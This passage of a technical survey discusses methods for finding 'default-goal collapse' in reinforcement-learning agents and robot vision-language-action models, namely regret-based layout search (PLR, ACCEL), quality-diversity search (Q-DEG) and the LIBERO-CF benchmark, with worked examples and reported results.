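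The difference also matters for testing. For example, the solver might succeed on a test half the time while the agent never does. With λ = 0.5, this test is feasible and has a return of 0, so the feasibility penalty ranks it above test B, whose return is 0.1. Its regret is only 0.5, so regret ranks it below B. The feasibility penalty thus favors harder tests, which are more likely to show that the agent lacks a skill than that it falls back on a default goal. Among the four tests in the table, both scores would choose B.

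The penalty takes a lot of compute when no solver exists. Lanier and colleagues trained a separate agent for every layout that the adversary proposed to learn whether the layout was feasible. They name as a limitation that their adversary proposed new layouts at random and did not learn to make better ones. Zhao and colleagues' rule of scoring 0 when every run fails avoids the extra training, but it also discards total collapses.

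Both regret and the penalty can fail to guide a search if most proposals are impossible, because all impossible tests get the same score, however close they are to a good one. Dennis and colleagues trained agents with an adversary that filled in the maze cell by cell. These agents solved paths of about 2 steps on average, compared with about 15 for agents trained with an adversary that placed a limited number of walls. They suspect that the cell-by-cell adversary began by producing mostly impossible mazes and so received no useful score. The product of regret and arrivals is zero on even more tests, so it may be best to maximize regret first and switch to the product once some candidates score above zero.

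### Naming the default goal

To compute the product, the tester needs to know the default goal before the search begins. One way to identify it is to count how often each goal occurs in the training data, separately for each scene if the data allow it, because a robot may have a different default in each kitchen. Another is to give the agent an empty instruction. If it goes to the ball, the ball is a good candidate.

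Neither source is reliable alone. Counting finds only labeled goals. In CoinRun, it would have suggested "coin", but the agent had learned something closer to "move right". An empty instruction is also an unfamiliar input, and an agent may respond to it differently than to the word "key". An agent may also have several default goals, as Chen and colleagues' robots did.

If the tester names the wrong default goal, the search misses the failure. Suppose that in a fifth test, E, the solver earns 0.95 and the agent never reaches the key. It goes to the green box in 90% of its runs and to the ball in 5%. The regret is 0.95, and the collapse is worse than in test C. But if the tester has named the ball as the default, the product is only 0.05, about the same as for the lost agent in test B.

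The tester can partly fix this by recording arrivals at every object and multiplying regret by the largest share for any object other than the commanded one. Test E then scores 0.86 and test C stays at 0.56. On a crowded table, however, a fumbling robot will often touch something, so only arrivals by a fairly direct route should count. The method also still misses defaults that are not objects, such as a direction of movement or a corner of the room.

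Plain regret can also reveal wrong goals that are missing from the list of defaults. Abdel Sadek and colleagues explicitly assume no prior knowledge of the rival goal, because an agent that pursues any wrong goal at the expense of the right one loses return. However, the results also include tests like B, so someone has to sort them afterwards. A tester who is unsure of the default goal can divide the runs between the two scores and use any wrong goals the regret search finds to correct the list of defaults for the other score.

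## Searching layouts by regret

There are too many layouts to measure regret on all of them, so a search needs a rule for choosing which to try. Robust prioritized level replay, an algorithm from unsupervised environment design, draws layouts at random and keeps those with the highest estimated regret. ACCEL, another algorithm from that field, does the same and also makes small random changes to the layouts it has kept. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used both to train agents that might otherwise learn a wrong goal. Their study is the closest evidence on how a regret search for default-goal collapse would behave.

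### Robust prioritized level replay

Prioritized level replay (PLR) keeps a buffer, a list of the K layouts with the highest estimated regret so far. The robust version, from *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, repeats four steps.

1. Choose at random, with fixed odds, between a new layout and a replay.
2. If the choice is a new layout, draw one from a random generator, run the agent on it and estimate the regret. The agent does not learn from this run.
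3. If the choice is a replay, draw a layout from the buffer, run the agent on it, train the agent on that run and update the estimate.
4. Put the layout in the buffer if its estimate is among the K highest.

Replays favor layouts with high estimates, and also layouts whose estimates are old, because the agent has changed since. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2022) gives the probability of replaying layout i as

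P(i) = (1 − ρ) · h(S_i)^(1/β) / Σ_j h(S_j)^(1/β) + ρ · (c − C_i) / Σ_j (c − C_j)

S_i is the estimated regret of layout i, and h(S_i) is 1 divided by the layout's rank by estimated regret. A smaller β concentrates replays on the top-ranked layouts. The current episode is c, the regret of layout i was last estimated in episode C_i, and ρ is the weight given to the age of that estimate. Suppose a buffer holds three layouts with ranks 1, 2 and 3, whose estimates are 10, 30 and 60 episodes old. With β = 1 and ρ = 0.1, the algorithm replays them with probabilities of about 50%, 28% and 22%.

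This version is "robust" because the agent doesn't learn from new layouts in step 2, whereas the original algorithm trained on those runs too. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* analyzes training as a game between the agent and the sources of its layouts, at an equilibrium where no player gains by changing strategy alone. If a regret-maximizing source supplies a share p of the training layouts and the rest are random, the agent's worst regret can exceed the lowest possible worst regret by up to 2(B⁺ − B⁻)(1 − p), where returns lie between B⁻ and B⁺. With returns from 0 to 1 and p = 0.9, the excess can be up to 0.2. Training only on the buffer removes this excess.

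### ACCEL

PLR doesn't use the layouts it finds to generate new ones. If the buffer holds a maze in which the agent takes a wrong turn, the next random maze is no more likely than before to resemble it. Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* that random search also becomes less likely to find useful layouts as the number of adjustable values grows.

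Their algorithm, Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels (ACCEL), adds a step after each replay, in which it makes a few random changes to a copy of the layout, such as adding or removing a wall or moving the goal. It then runs the agent on the edited copy, again without learning from the run, and adds it to the buffer if its estimated regret is high enough. In the maze experiments, ACCEL started from empty rooms, but its mazes soon had more walls and longer solution paths than those of the other methods. Its agents solved nearly all of a set of unfamiliar mazes, many of them hand-designed, while PLR's agents solved fewer than 80%.

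ACCEL relies on the assumption that regret varies smoothly, so that a small edit to a high-regret layout usually gives another high-regret layout. This assumption holds only partly for default-goal collapse. In the 5 × 3 maze above, an agent that always walks to the ball when the command is "key" has regret 0 if the key is at b1, on the way to the ball, but regret 1 if the key is at a2, one cell away diagonally. Moving the key from a2 to a3 and then to b3 lowers the regret only to 0.9 and then 0.81.

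Regret therefore changes gradually among distinguishing layouts but can jump at the boundary with other layouts. Once a search has found one distinguishing layout, small edits will produce many more. Until then, the regret estimates can't guide the search, because every key position along the corridor scores 0.

### Why regret exposes a wrong goal

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove two theorems about training, one for the usual objective of a high average return and one for minimax regret.

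According to Theorem 1, described earlier, training for a high average may produce the wrong goal if the share α of distinguishing layouts is no larger than the slack ε that training allows. For example, suppose a mouse trains on 10,000 mazes, and the cheese is in the top-left corner in all but 100 of them, so α = 0.01. A policy that always goes to the corner loses at most 1 in each of those 100 mazes, so its average is at most 0.01 below the best. If ε = 0.01, training can produce this policy.

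The same policy can do very badly in use. Suppose a share β = 0.9 of the mazes in use are distinguishing, and the policy loses more than C = 0.75 in each. Its average shortfall is then more than βC = 0.675. The condition α ≤ ε is sufficient to make this possible, but not necessary. If the policy lost only 0.5 in each distinguishing maze, its failure could be hidden equally well with a share of 2%.

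Theorem 2 replaces the average with the worst case. An adversary may choose any mixture Λ of layouts, and G(π; Λ) is the policy's expected regret on that mixture. Training must find a policy whose worst regret is within ε of the lowest achievable:

max_Λ G(π; Λ) ≤ min_π′ max_Λ G(π′; Λ) + ε

The adversary could have chosen the mixture of layouts in use, so the policy's regret in use is no higher than its worst regret. The lowest achievable worst regret is 0, because an agent that sees the whole layout can act optimally in each one. The policy's return in use is therefore within ε of the best possible, however rare distinguishing layouts were in training. The corner-seeking mouse fails the condition, since its regret is above 0.75 in some mazes where it misses the cheese.

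The theorem rests on strong assumptions:

- The adversary can propose every layout that occurs in use.
- The agent observes the whole layout.
- The reward correctly identifies the true goal even in rare, distinguishing layouts, and the agent can train there.
- The adversary finds the worst mixture exactly. If it only comes within δ of the worst, the guaranteed loss grows from ε to ε + δ.
- Training succeeds in reaching the objective, which no current algorithm ensures.

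Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove a converse, that a policy whose return is within ε of the best under every mixture of layouts must satisfy the minimax regret condition.

### The grid-world experiments

The experiments compare the theorems with real training in the three grid worlds. The wrong goal is the corner in Cheese in the Corner, the keys in Keys and Chests, and the dish in Cheese on a Dish, where the cheese and the dish usually share a cell.

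The researchers mixed distinguishing layouts into the training supply at shares from 0.00001 to 0.1, with shares of 0 and 1 for comparison. They trained agents with domain randomization, which draws layouts at random from this supply, or with one of two search methods, robust PLR or ACCEL. Both search methods used one of the two regret estimates described earlier, from an exact solver or from past runs. For Keys and Chests, the solver compares 21,600 collection orders. The researchers then tested each trained agent on 256 distinguishing layouts.

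| World | Share of distinguishing layouts that random sampling needed | Regret search |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | about 10% | every method held up at 1%, and some at lower shares |
| Cheese on a Dish | about 1% | held up at lower shares |
| Keys and Chests | about 10% | held up at lower shares with the exact solver, but ACCEL with estimated returns did worse than random sampling |

ACCEL with the exact solver was the most robust combination, and it stayed robust in all three worlds at every share above zero. PLR with estimated returns was the least robust search method overall.

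Agents trained on randomly drawn layouts did well in ordinary ones. When they scored poorly in distinguishing layouts, they still scored well on the wrong goal, by reaching the corner or the dish, or by carrying more keys than they could use.

The search methods worked because the adversary selected distinguishing layouts far more often than they occurred in the supply. In the published settings for the two cheese worlds, the agent trained for 200 million steps in about 6,100 batches, and robust PLR drew about two batches of 256 new layouts for each training batch, or roughly 3 million new layouts in total. If a share of 0.001 of these are distinguishing, that is about 3,000 layouts, enough to fill most of the buffer's 4,096 places. If the share is 0.00001, there are only about 30.

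Longer training did not make up for the lack of search. In Cheese on a Dish, agents trained on random draws for 1.5 billion steps still did worse at the lowest shares than most search-trained agents did after 200 million.

The 10% and 1% thresholds depend on details of the world. In Cheese on a Dish, the agent's input repeats the dish's position six times and gives the cheese's position once, to make the dish more prominent. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues gave the dish's position only once, all methods were fairly robust even with a small share of distinguishing training data. Langosco and colleagues found that 2% was enough in CoinRun. A developer therefore can't determine a safe share from these experiments.

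When the researchers had the adversary search for the lowest return instead of the highest regret, mazes with unreachable cheese made up about 80% of its buffer in Cheese in the Corner for most training mixtures, compared with about 18% of the supply of ordinary layouts. The resulting agents did poorly even in ordinary mazes.

### Where the search broke down

In Keys and Chests, a search can go wrong if it estimates regret from past runs. Distinguishing layouts have only 3 chests, and the agent rarely opens them quickly by chance, so its best run falls far short of what is possible.

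For example, suppose a key-hoarding agent opens one chest in its best run on such a layout and 0.8 on average. Ignoring the discount, its estimated regret is 0.2. A solver could open all three, so its true regret is 2.2. On an ordinary layout, the same agent might open three chests in its best run and two on average, for an estimate of 1. The buffer would keep the ordinary layout, and ACCEL would then edit it to make more like it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suspect that this is why the more flexible ACCEL misgeneralized more than PLR.

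The edits were another limitation, because in the main experiments they could copy distinguishing mazes but hardly create them. The researchers compared this edit rule, called identity, with three others, each of which makes 12 small edits to a layout. The rules for Cheese in the Corner are as follows.

| Edit rule | Effect on the cheese | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | stays where it is | copied distinguishing layouts well but could not create them |
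| Constant | the last edit puts it in a random cell with probability α, and otherwise in the corner | weaker than identity |
| Binomial | each edit has a 1 in 12 chance of replacing it in the way the constant rule does | between identity and constant |
| Unrestricted | the last edit always puts it in a random cell | prevented the failure even at α = 0 |

The constant rule can create distinguishing layouts, but it also destroys them. At α = 0.01, it moves the cheese back to the corner in 99% of the copies it makes of a distinguishing layout. The identity rule destroys none, which explains why it does better when the supply contains at least a few distinguishing layouts.

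At α = 0, the identity rule has nothing to copy and the unrestricted rule succeeds. This is good evidence that the search space matters, but weaker evidence that regret is a useful guide. A random cell is seldom the corner, so nearly every edited maze is distinguishing before the adversary compares any scores. Much of the search is already done if the tester knows that moving the cheese is the right edit.

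### From training method to test

To test a finished agent with these algorithms, the tester needs to freeze the policy, drop the training step, and let the adversary choose the command as well as the layout. This should find default-goal collapse, but that is an inference, because Abdel Sadek and colleagues gave their agents no command, used one fixed true goal in each world, and searched only during training.

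The resulting loop for the maze with the ball, key and box might look like this:

1. Draw a command and a layout at random, run the agent on them several times, and run the reference solver.
2. Subtract the agent's average return from the solver's, and keep the test if the difference is among the K largest.
3. Pick a kept test and make a few random edits to the walls, the objects' positions or the command.
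4. Score the edited test in the same way and keep it if its regret is high enough.
5. Repeat until the budget runs out, then score the best tests again on new runs.

Freezing the policy simplifies the algorithm. The original and robust versions of PLR become the same, because the agent learns from neither kind of run. Estimates also don't go out of date, so the tester can drop the age term (ρ = 0) and average all runs on the same test to reduce noise. But as explained earlier, the estimate from past runs is useless for a completely collapsed agent, so the test version depends much more on a separate solver.

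Searching over commands as well as layouts fits the theory with little trouble. The theorems assume one fixed reward function, and a reward of 1 for touching the object named in the command counts as one function if the command is part of the state.

Theorem 2 doesn't carry over as directly, because it describes a policy that training has already optimized against the adversary. For a frozen policy, if the agent loses more than C on any test by pursuing its default goal, its regret on that test is above C. Proving that no test in the space has a regret above C would therefore rule out such a loss. A search can't prove this, because it finds only the highest regret among the tests it tried. If one test in ten million exposes the fallback to the default goal, 3 million random draws have a 74% chance of missing it.

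The experiments with edit rules suggest that the search should be able to edit the command. If every starting test uses the command "ball" and edits change only the walls, the search for collapse onto the ball is in the same position as ACCEL's identity rule at α = 0. If commands are instead drawn evenly from three objects, two-thirds of the tests already name something other than the ball, and the regret score is needed only to find layouts in which the agent ignores those commands. This is useful mainly for a partly collapsed agent, since one that always goes to the ball would fail a large share of random tests anyway.

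### Better regret estimates

Regret search does not always beat random sampling, even in training. Rutherford and colleagues found that leading methods, including PLR and ACCEL, did no better than random layouts in a navigation task with several robots, which they attribute to poor estimates of regret. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* still describes misestimated regret as a fundamental challenge and says it can cause a generator to miss informative tasks.

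Mead and colleagues tested their estimate, Maximised Negative Advantage, in mazes with a locked door. The agent can reach the goal without the key in most random mazes, so mazes that require the key are rare, as distinguishing layouts are. PLR did extremely poorly with the two older estimates, positive value loss and MaxMC, but with Maximised Negative Advantage it did better than any other existing method.

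Mead and colleagues set the new score to 0 for any layout that the agent has never solved. In a test, this would discard total collapses, as Zhao and colleagues' rule would. A tester should apply Mead and colleagues' rule to the solver's record instead of the agent's.

Mead and colleagues also found that replay becomes less effective in larger mazes. As the side of the maze grew from 13 to 17 and then 21 cells, PLR and ACCEL fell well behind a trained generator that builds the maze piece by piece as the agent sees it. This gives the generator quicker feedback on which pieces cause the agent trouble, though training takes about four times as long. In a test for collapse, however, if the agent walked straight to the ball, the generator would never build the rest of the maze, and a solver could not show that the key was reachable. The tester would have to complete the maze after the run.

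*TRACED* (2025) adds a term to positive value loss (PVL). The term, ATPL, measures how badly a learned model predicts the environment's next state. The paper bounds the error of the two estimates as follows, where k and C₀ are constants and w is the weight of the new term:

|Regret − PVL| ≤ C₀ + k · ATPL

|Regret − (PVL + w · ATPL)| ≤ C₀ + |k − w| · ATPL

If w equals k, the last term disappears and only C₀ remains. This improves the worst-case bound, but not necessarily every estimate. It may also help little with collapse, because an agent that takes a familiar route to a familiar ball moves through states that the model probably predicts well. The new term would then be close to 0 just when the regret is high.

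Solving each test separately avoids these problems but takes more computation. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that Lanier and colleagues' method, which trains a new agent for each layout, has to trade accurate estimates against the number of layouts. If one solution takes 10 million steps, a billion steps cover 100 layouts. The paper instead trains a classifier to predict which settings are feasible and uses its output as a stand-in for the best achievable return. A tester could train a similar classifier on a solver's past successes and failures, but this would introduce new errors wherever the classifier is wrong.

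### Stagnation

A search can go wrong even when it computes regret exactly. Even the best-trained agent has a regret of 1 on the fork described earlier, which is more than any ordinary maze can reach. Beukman and colleagues show that an adversary that maximizes regret ends up choosing each version of the fork half the time and never choosing an ordinary maze. The agent can't improve at the fork and no longer trains on the mazes where it could. They call this regret stagnation.

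Stagnation undermines the protection against wrong goals. An agent that guesses at the fork and always goes to the default goal in ordinary mazes has a worst-case regret of 1, the lowest achievable, so it satisfies the minimax regret condition. Abdel Sadek and colleagues account for this in a version of Theorem 2 for agents with a limited view, where the bound on the loss rises from ε to ε + g. Here g is the unavoidable regret on the adversary's worst mixture minus the unavoidable regret on the layouts in use. If only ordinary mazes occur in use, g is 1 − 0 = 1, and the bound gives no protection.

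Beukman and colleagues propose a remedy that works in rounds. The first round finds a minimax regret policy and the layouts that its adversary chooses. The next round fixes the agent's behavior in every situation that can arise in those layouts, removes the layouts from the adversary's options, and solves the game again for the rest. Each round leaves regret on the removed layouts unchanged and never raises the worst regret on the remaining ones. Beukman and colleagues acknowledge that continuing until no layouts are left is infeasible in practice.

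The search can also stagnate when the agent is frozen. During training, the agent learns from the layouts in the buffer, so their regret falls and other layouts replace them. A frozen agent keeps failing the same layouts in the same way. Once the search has found one maze in which the agent ignores the key, it can move a distant wall and get another maze with the same regret, until variants of that one failure fill all 4,096 places in the buffer. The tester would still not know whether the agent also falls back on the green box, or whether it ignores the key in mazes with a very different shape.

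## Searching layouts for many different failures

Near-copies of one failure don't matter to a tester who needs only one example. The simplest way to find a failure is local search on a frozen agent. The tester starts from one layout, makes a small change, runs the agent several times, and keeps the change if the agent succeeds less often than before. Local search uses only these success rates, so it works on any agent the tester can run, even without access to its internals.

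### Local search in mazes

In an early demonstration, *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, Ruderman, Everett and colleagues studied agents that navigated program-generated 3D mazes in first person to find a goal. Agents of this kind had recently reached human performance on average. The researchers optimized the structure of the mazes to make the agents fail, and found surprisingly simple mazes in which the agents did not reach the goal.

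*Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) describes the search as derivative-free. It lowers the agent's average reward by trial and comparison, without calculating how each wall affects that reward. Random sampling almost never produced a maze in which the agent was likely to fail. In the mazes the search found, the agent remained likely to fail even after the researchers removed many of the walls.

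Removing walls would also help in a search for default-goal collapse. Suppose the agent goes to the ball under the command "key" in a maze with 40 walls. The tester removes one wall at a time, runs the agent again, and puts the wall back if the failure disappears. If the agent still goes to the ball in a nearly empty room with the key close by, a confusing route can't be the reason. After each removal, the tester has to check that the layout is still distinguishing, since a missing wall can put the key on the way to the ball.

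Ruderman and colleagues' result is not itself evidence of collapse, because a low reward shows that the agent missed the goal but not whether it wandered or headed competently for another place.

The failures also transferred between agents, even those with significantly different network designs. A tester might therefore search for mazes that make a small, fast agent fail, then test a slower agent that needs more compute on those mazes. A second agent with a different network design may fail in the same mazes, so an agent used as the reference solver needs different training too.

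### Why a search for the worst case repeats itself

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, consider a tester who already knows the probability f\*(x) that the agent fails on each layout x. The fastest way to observe a failure is then to run the agent repeatedly on the layout where f\* is highest. If the agent fails 90% of the time in one maze and 80% of the time in a very different one, the fastest strategy never tries the second maze, even if the agent fails there for a different reason.

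In practice f\* is unknown, so Uesato and colleagues train a network to predict it. A fully trained agent fails too rarely for the network to learn from its failures. After 300,000 runs of training, their simulated humanoid fell about once in 110,000 runs. They therefore use records from earlier in training, when the agent fell more often. The search draws a batch of starting conditions at random, runs the agent on the one with the highest predicted failure rate, and repeats this with a new batch until the agent fails. Drawing a new batch each time keeps the search from getting stuck on a starting condition whose failure rate the network greatly overestimates.

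This search found a fall after 33 runs on average for the median humanoid agent, compared with 110,000 runs for random testing. For a simulated racing car, the figures were 5 and 1,000. The search stops at the first failure, so these numbers measure its speed, not the variety of failures it finds.

The method also assumes that earlier versions of the agent fail in related ways, which may not be true for collapse. The maze agent wanders early in training and walks straight to the ball only later. A predictor that learned from the wandering would favor long, winding corridors, where a tester is more likely to find a lost agent than a collapsed one.

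Buffers that rank layouts by regret can narrow in the same way. In an experiment by Beukman and colleagues, the search replayed almost only forks where the agent couldn't see the goal, and the agent did poorly in ordinary mazes.

### Quality diversity

Quality diversity replaces the single ranking with many separate ones. The tester chooses a few features that describe a test or the agent's behavior on it, and divides the range of those features into cells, which together form the archive. Each cell holds the highest-scoring test so far whose features fall in that cell, called the incumbent. The basic algorithm of this family is MAP-Elites.

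1. Draw some tests at random, run the agent on them, and put each one in its cell.
2. Pick an incumbent from the archive and edit a copy of it.
3. Run the agent on the copy and work out its score and its cell.
4. Store the copy if the cell is empty or if the copy beats the incumbent. Otherwise discard it.
5. Go back to step 2 until the budget runs out.

In the maze, each cell might cover a range of lengths for the shortest route to the key, with regret as the score. Suppose the search has found thousands of mazes with short routes and a regret of 0.9, and then finds one with a 25-step route and a regret of 0.6. The archive keeps the new maze because it is the best in its cell, whereas a single ranking by regret would discard it. The mazes with short routes share a cell, so the archive keeps only one of them.

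The search thus keeps a layout if it is new or better than others like it. Keeping mediocre layouts also helps the search, because editing a maze with a regret of 0.3 may lead to a kind of failure that no edit to the current best maze would reach.

The tester's choice of features decides what counts as different. An archive sorted by lighting would fill up with one failure under many lamps.

### Q-DEG

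The most detailed application to robots is Q-DEG, which Zhao and colleagues use to search for tabletop scenes, working on one scene per step. They applied it to three vision-language-action models (π0-FAST, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5) on the ten pick-and-place tasks of LIBERO-Spatial, whose instructions identify a bowl by its location.

The search proposes values for the 25 scene parameters, and the repair program described earlier corrects any scene that contradicts the instruction.

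The score rises with the number of failures in four runs but drops to zero if all four fail. A scene is "feasibly adversarial" if the robot fails at least once and succeeds at least once.

Zhao and colleagues sort scenes into cells by the model's internal activations, the numbers its network computes on the way to an action. There are 1,024 of these for π0.5 and 4,096 for OpenVLA-OFT, which is too many to divide into cells. The researchers therefore collect activations from 32 slightly altered scenes per task, use principal component analysis to find the two directions in which the activations vary most, and divide those into a grid of 100 × 100 cells. Two scenes count as different if the network processes them differently, so the tester does not have to guess which properties of a scene matter.

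**Update.** The search algorithm, CMA-MAE, draws proposals from a bell-shaped distribution over the parameters and shifts the distribution toward proposals that did well. Doing well means exceeding a threshold t that belongs to the cell. When a scene with score f exceeds it, the threshold rises to

t ← (1 − α) t + α f

Zhao and colleagues set α to 0.1. If thresholds start at 0 and scenes in one cell keep scoring 0.75, the first scene exceeds the threshold by 0.75 and raises it to 0.075. The second exceeds it by 0.675. After ten such scenes the threshold is about 0.49 and an eleventh gains only 0.26, so a new cell with a score of 0.5 is a better place to search. With α = 0 the threshold would never move and the algorithm would always favor the cells with the highest failure rates, while with α = 1 a second scene with the same score would gain nothing.

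A budget of 3,200 runs allows 800 scenes at four runs each, which can fill at most 8% of the grid's 10,000 cells. Most scenes in the grid have therefore probably competed with few others for their cell. Because the grid is so fine, two scenes in neighboring cells may also differ very little. Zhao and colleagues also report that the two directions capture only about half of the variation in the activations, and they suggest newer algorithms that need no cells.

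### What the search found

Zhao and colleagues tested two other methods with the same budget. One makes small random changes to the default scenes. The other, CMA-ES, adapts its distribution as Q-DEG does but optimizes only for failure rate. To measure how varied the scenes were, they passed a picture of each one through an image-recognition network and compared the resulting representations.

All three methods found hundreds of feasibly adversarial scenes, although the models complete more than 96% of the default tasks. Random changes produced scenes close to the originals and caused few failures in the two stronger models, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5. The failure-only search found about as many scenes as Q-DEG, but they clustered around a few configurations. Q-DEG's scenes were the most varied for every model. On π0.5, the hardest model to make fail, Q-DEG also found more scenes than the failure-only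 search, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to varied scenes helping the search reach unusual ones.

Wider random sampling does not replace search. When Zhao and colleagues sampled every parameter evenly across its permitted range, they got an average of 0 usable scenes for π0-FAST, 29 for OpenVLA-OFT and 179 for π0.5. Most of the scenes were so unlike the training data that the robots failed every time. The scoring rule discards such scenes and does not distinguish impossible tasks from tasks the robot was unprepared for.

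The picture comparison measures only how different the scenes look, so a varied set of scenes can still produce just one kind of failure. For example, a robot can reach for the same wrong bowl on a hundred tables that look nothing alike.

### Fine-tuning on the finds

Zhao and colleagues then trained each model further on its own successful runs in the scenes each method had found. They held back 20% of the scenes for evaluation and ran the models four times on each. The success rates for π0.5, in percent, were as follows.

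| Evaluation scenes | Before | After random changes | After failure-only search | After Q-DEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default tasks | 98.4 | 85.6 | 93.6 | 95.6 |
| From random changes | 77.4 | 78.0 | 83.3 | 88.1 |
| From failure-only search | 55.0 | 49.4 | 69.2 | 58.0 |
| From Q-DEG | 38.0 | 61.8 | 70.5 | 81.8 |
| Average of the four | 67.2 | 68.7 | 79.1 | 80.9 |

Training on Q-DEG's scenes raised performance on its held-out scenes from 38.0% to 81.8%, the largest gain in the study, while performance on default tasks fell by 2.8 points. But the model trained on failure-only scenes is nearly as good on average, and it is 11 points better on failure-only scenes. Training π0.5 on the evenly sampled scenes also worked fairly well. It reached 60.2% on the failure-only scenes, slightly more than with Q-DEG's scenes.

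Results for the other two models were mixed. OpenVLA-OFT gained most from Q-DEG, which raised its average from 61.4% to 79.2%, compared with 70.1% for random changes and 64.8% for failure-only search. π0-FAST's average rose only from 52.2% to 56.1%, and its success on the default tasks fell from 96.8% to 89.6%. Zhao and colleagues conclude that Q-DEG causes less forgetting of the default tasks than the other methods, but OpenVLA-OFT lost 2.4 points on those tasks with Q-DEG and 1.4 with random changes.

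With only four runs per scene, some of the "adversarial" scenes were probably found by chance. During the search, π0.5 failed at least once in four runs on every scene produced by random changes, so its success rate on these scenes was at most 75%. In the evaluation, the unchanged model succeeded 77.4% of the time.

These gains don't show that a model relies more on its instruction. The training added more scenes for each instruction but never paired a familiar scene with a different instruction. A model could improve just as much by recognizing the task from the objects on the table and ignoring the instruction.

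### Trials on a real robot

Zhao and colleagues also tried the method on a physical Kinova JACO arm with two tasks, grabbing a bowl from the center of the table and grabbing a bowl next to a plate. They built simulated copies of both tasks and trained π0.5 on 40 simulated demonstrations of each. They then gave each search method 832 simulated runs to find difficult scenes and trained further on the successful runs. For a fair comparison, they gave the base model the same amount of extra training on the original demonstrations.

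Each model made 20 real attempts at each task. An attempt counted as a success if the gripper got around the rim of the correct bowl within three minutes. The Q-DEG model moved to the target bowl more consistently than the others. But with only 20 attempts, a measured success rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points.

In the task with the plate, the base model often moved to the same empty area to the upper right of the target bowl, while the model trained on failure-only scenes often ended up to the lower right of it. Zhao and colleagues suggest that these models had overfitted to spatial patterns in their training data. This resembles an agent whose default goal is a place, like the CoinRun agent that kept moving right. To confirm it, a tester would have to move the bowl far away and see whether the gripper still went to the same point on the table. If it instead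 missed the bowl by the same distance as before, the problem would be calibration.

### Cells for the goal the agent reached

Q-DEG is a poor detector of default-goal collapse because it keeps the instruction fixed and counts every failure alike. *Red-Teaming Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Prompt Generation* (Srikanth, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same approach to search over the wording of instructions, but varying the wording alone does not distinguish between kinds of failure.

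An archive built on failure rates doesn't distinguish collapse from poor execution, and can even discard cases of collapse. For example, a robot might pick up the wrong bowl in two of four runs in one scene, and drop the right bowl in three of four in another. If both scenes activate the network in similar ways, they fall into the same cell, and the dropped-bowl scene replaces the more informative wrong-bowl scene. A scene in which the robot picks up the wrong bowl every time scores zero and never enters the archive.

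A tester could avoid both problems by defining the cells by the goal the agent reached. This is a proposal, not a published method. The tester would run the agent repeatedly on each test and record where each run ended. Each ending other than the commanded goal would have its own cell, including one for runs that reach no object. A test's score in a cell would be its regret, measured with a reference solver, multiplied by the share of runs with that ending.

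Three tests from the earlier score comparison illustrate this. All use the command "key". The agent usually gets lost in test B, goes to the ball in test C and goes to the green box in test E. We assume that runs that don't end at the key, the ball or the box reached no object.

| Test | Regret | Score in cell "ball" | Score in cell "box" | Score in cell "no object" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0 | **0.68** |
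| C | 0.75 | **0.56** | 0 | 0.04 |
| E | 0.95 | 0.05 | **0.86** | 0.05 |

Each test becomes the incumbent of a different cell. A search that ranked all three by regret would put E first and B second, and might drop C. With this archive, the tester can identify the default goal from the high-scoring cells and does not have to name it beforehand. Total collapse also gets the highest score instead of zero, as long as the solver can reach the key.

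A second feature can keep variety within each kind of failure. If the tester also divides layouts into four ranges by the length of the route to the commanded object, the archive shows whether the agent goes to the ball only when the key is far away or also when the key is next to the start. Three commands, three wrong endings for each and four ranges make 36 cells. At 20 runs per test, Zhao and colleagues' budget of 3,200 runs would allow 160 tests, or only four to five per cell. It would therefore make sense to give every test a few runs and save the full 20 for layouts that seem about to replace the one already in their cell.

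Recording how a run ends is easy in simulation because the simulator tracks every object's position. On a real table, someone has to watch the runs or analyze video of them. As before, reaching an object should count only if the robot took a fairly direct route to it.

Defaults that are not objects are harder to handle. "Move right" would fall into the cell for runs that reach no object, along with aimless wandering. The tester could divide that cell by where each run ended. If runs in many different layouts end at the same spot, that spot is a candidate for a default goal. In the trials with the real arm, this would have given the empty area beside the bowl its own cell.

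Changing only the layout can't fill the whole archive. If every test uses the command "key", two-thirds of the cells stay empty, and the tester learns nothing about what the agent does when the command is "box".

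## Searching over goals and instructions

The simplest way to vary the command is to take a familiar scene and command each goal the agent could achieve there but hasn't practiced there. In the maze with the ball, the key and the box, the tester keeps the layout in which the agent has always gone to the ball, then commands "key" and "box" in turn.

### LIBERO-CF

Fang and colleagues did this for robots with LIBERO-CF, a benchmark that keeps LIBERO's scene layouts and assigns them new instructions. It has 50 tasks in four suites, and each model ran every task 50 times. The benchmark measures how often a model completed the commanded task and, separately, how often it completed the task it was trained on in that scene. The table gives both success rates, in percent, for π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT.

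| Suite | Tasks | What the new instruction names | π0.5, commanded task | π0.5, practiced task | OpenVLA-OFT, commanded task | OpenVLA-OFT, practiced task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CF-Spatial | 15 | an object that used to be background | 24.4 | 56.9 | 1.1 | 80.7 |
| CF-Object | 10 | a different object | 5.8 | 66.8 | 0.0 | 97.6 |
| CF-Long | 10 | new targets in a task with several steps | 15.8 | 50.4 | 0.2 | 54.4 |
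| CF-OOD | 15 | an object absent from the last stage of training | 6.9 | 69.6 | 0.1 | 81.7 |
| Average of the suites | | | 13.2 | 60.9 | 0.4 | 78.6 |

The practiced-task columns show that in most runs the robot completed a practiced pick-and-place task from start to finish. That takes competence, so clumsiness or confusion doesn't explain why it failed the commanded task in those runs. π0 and X-VLA behaved similarly. π0 completed 9.6% of the commanded tasks and 45.0% of the practiced ones, and X-VLA completed 13.8% and 39.3%. In CF-Long, however, X-VLA completed the commanded task in 47.6% of runs and the practiced one in only 9.1%.

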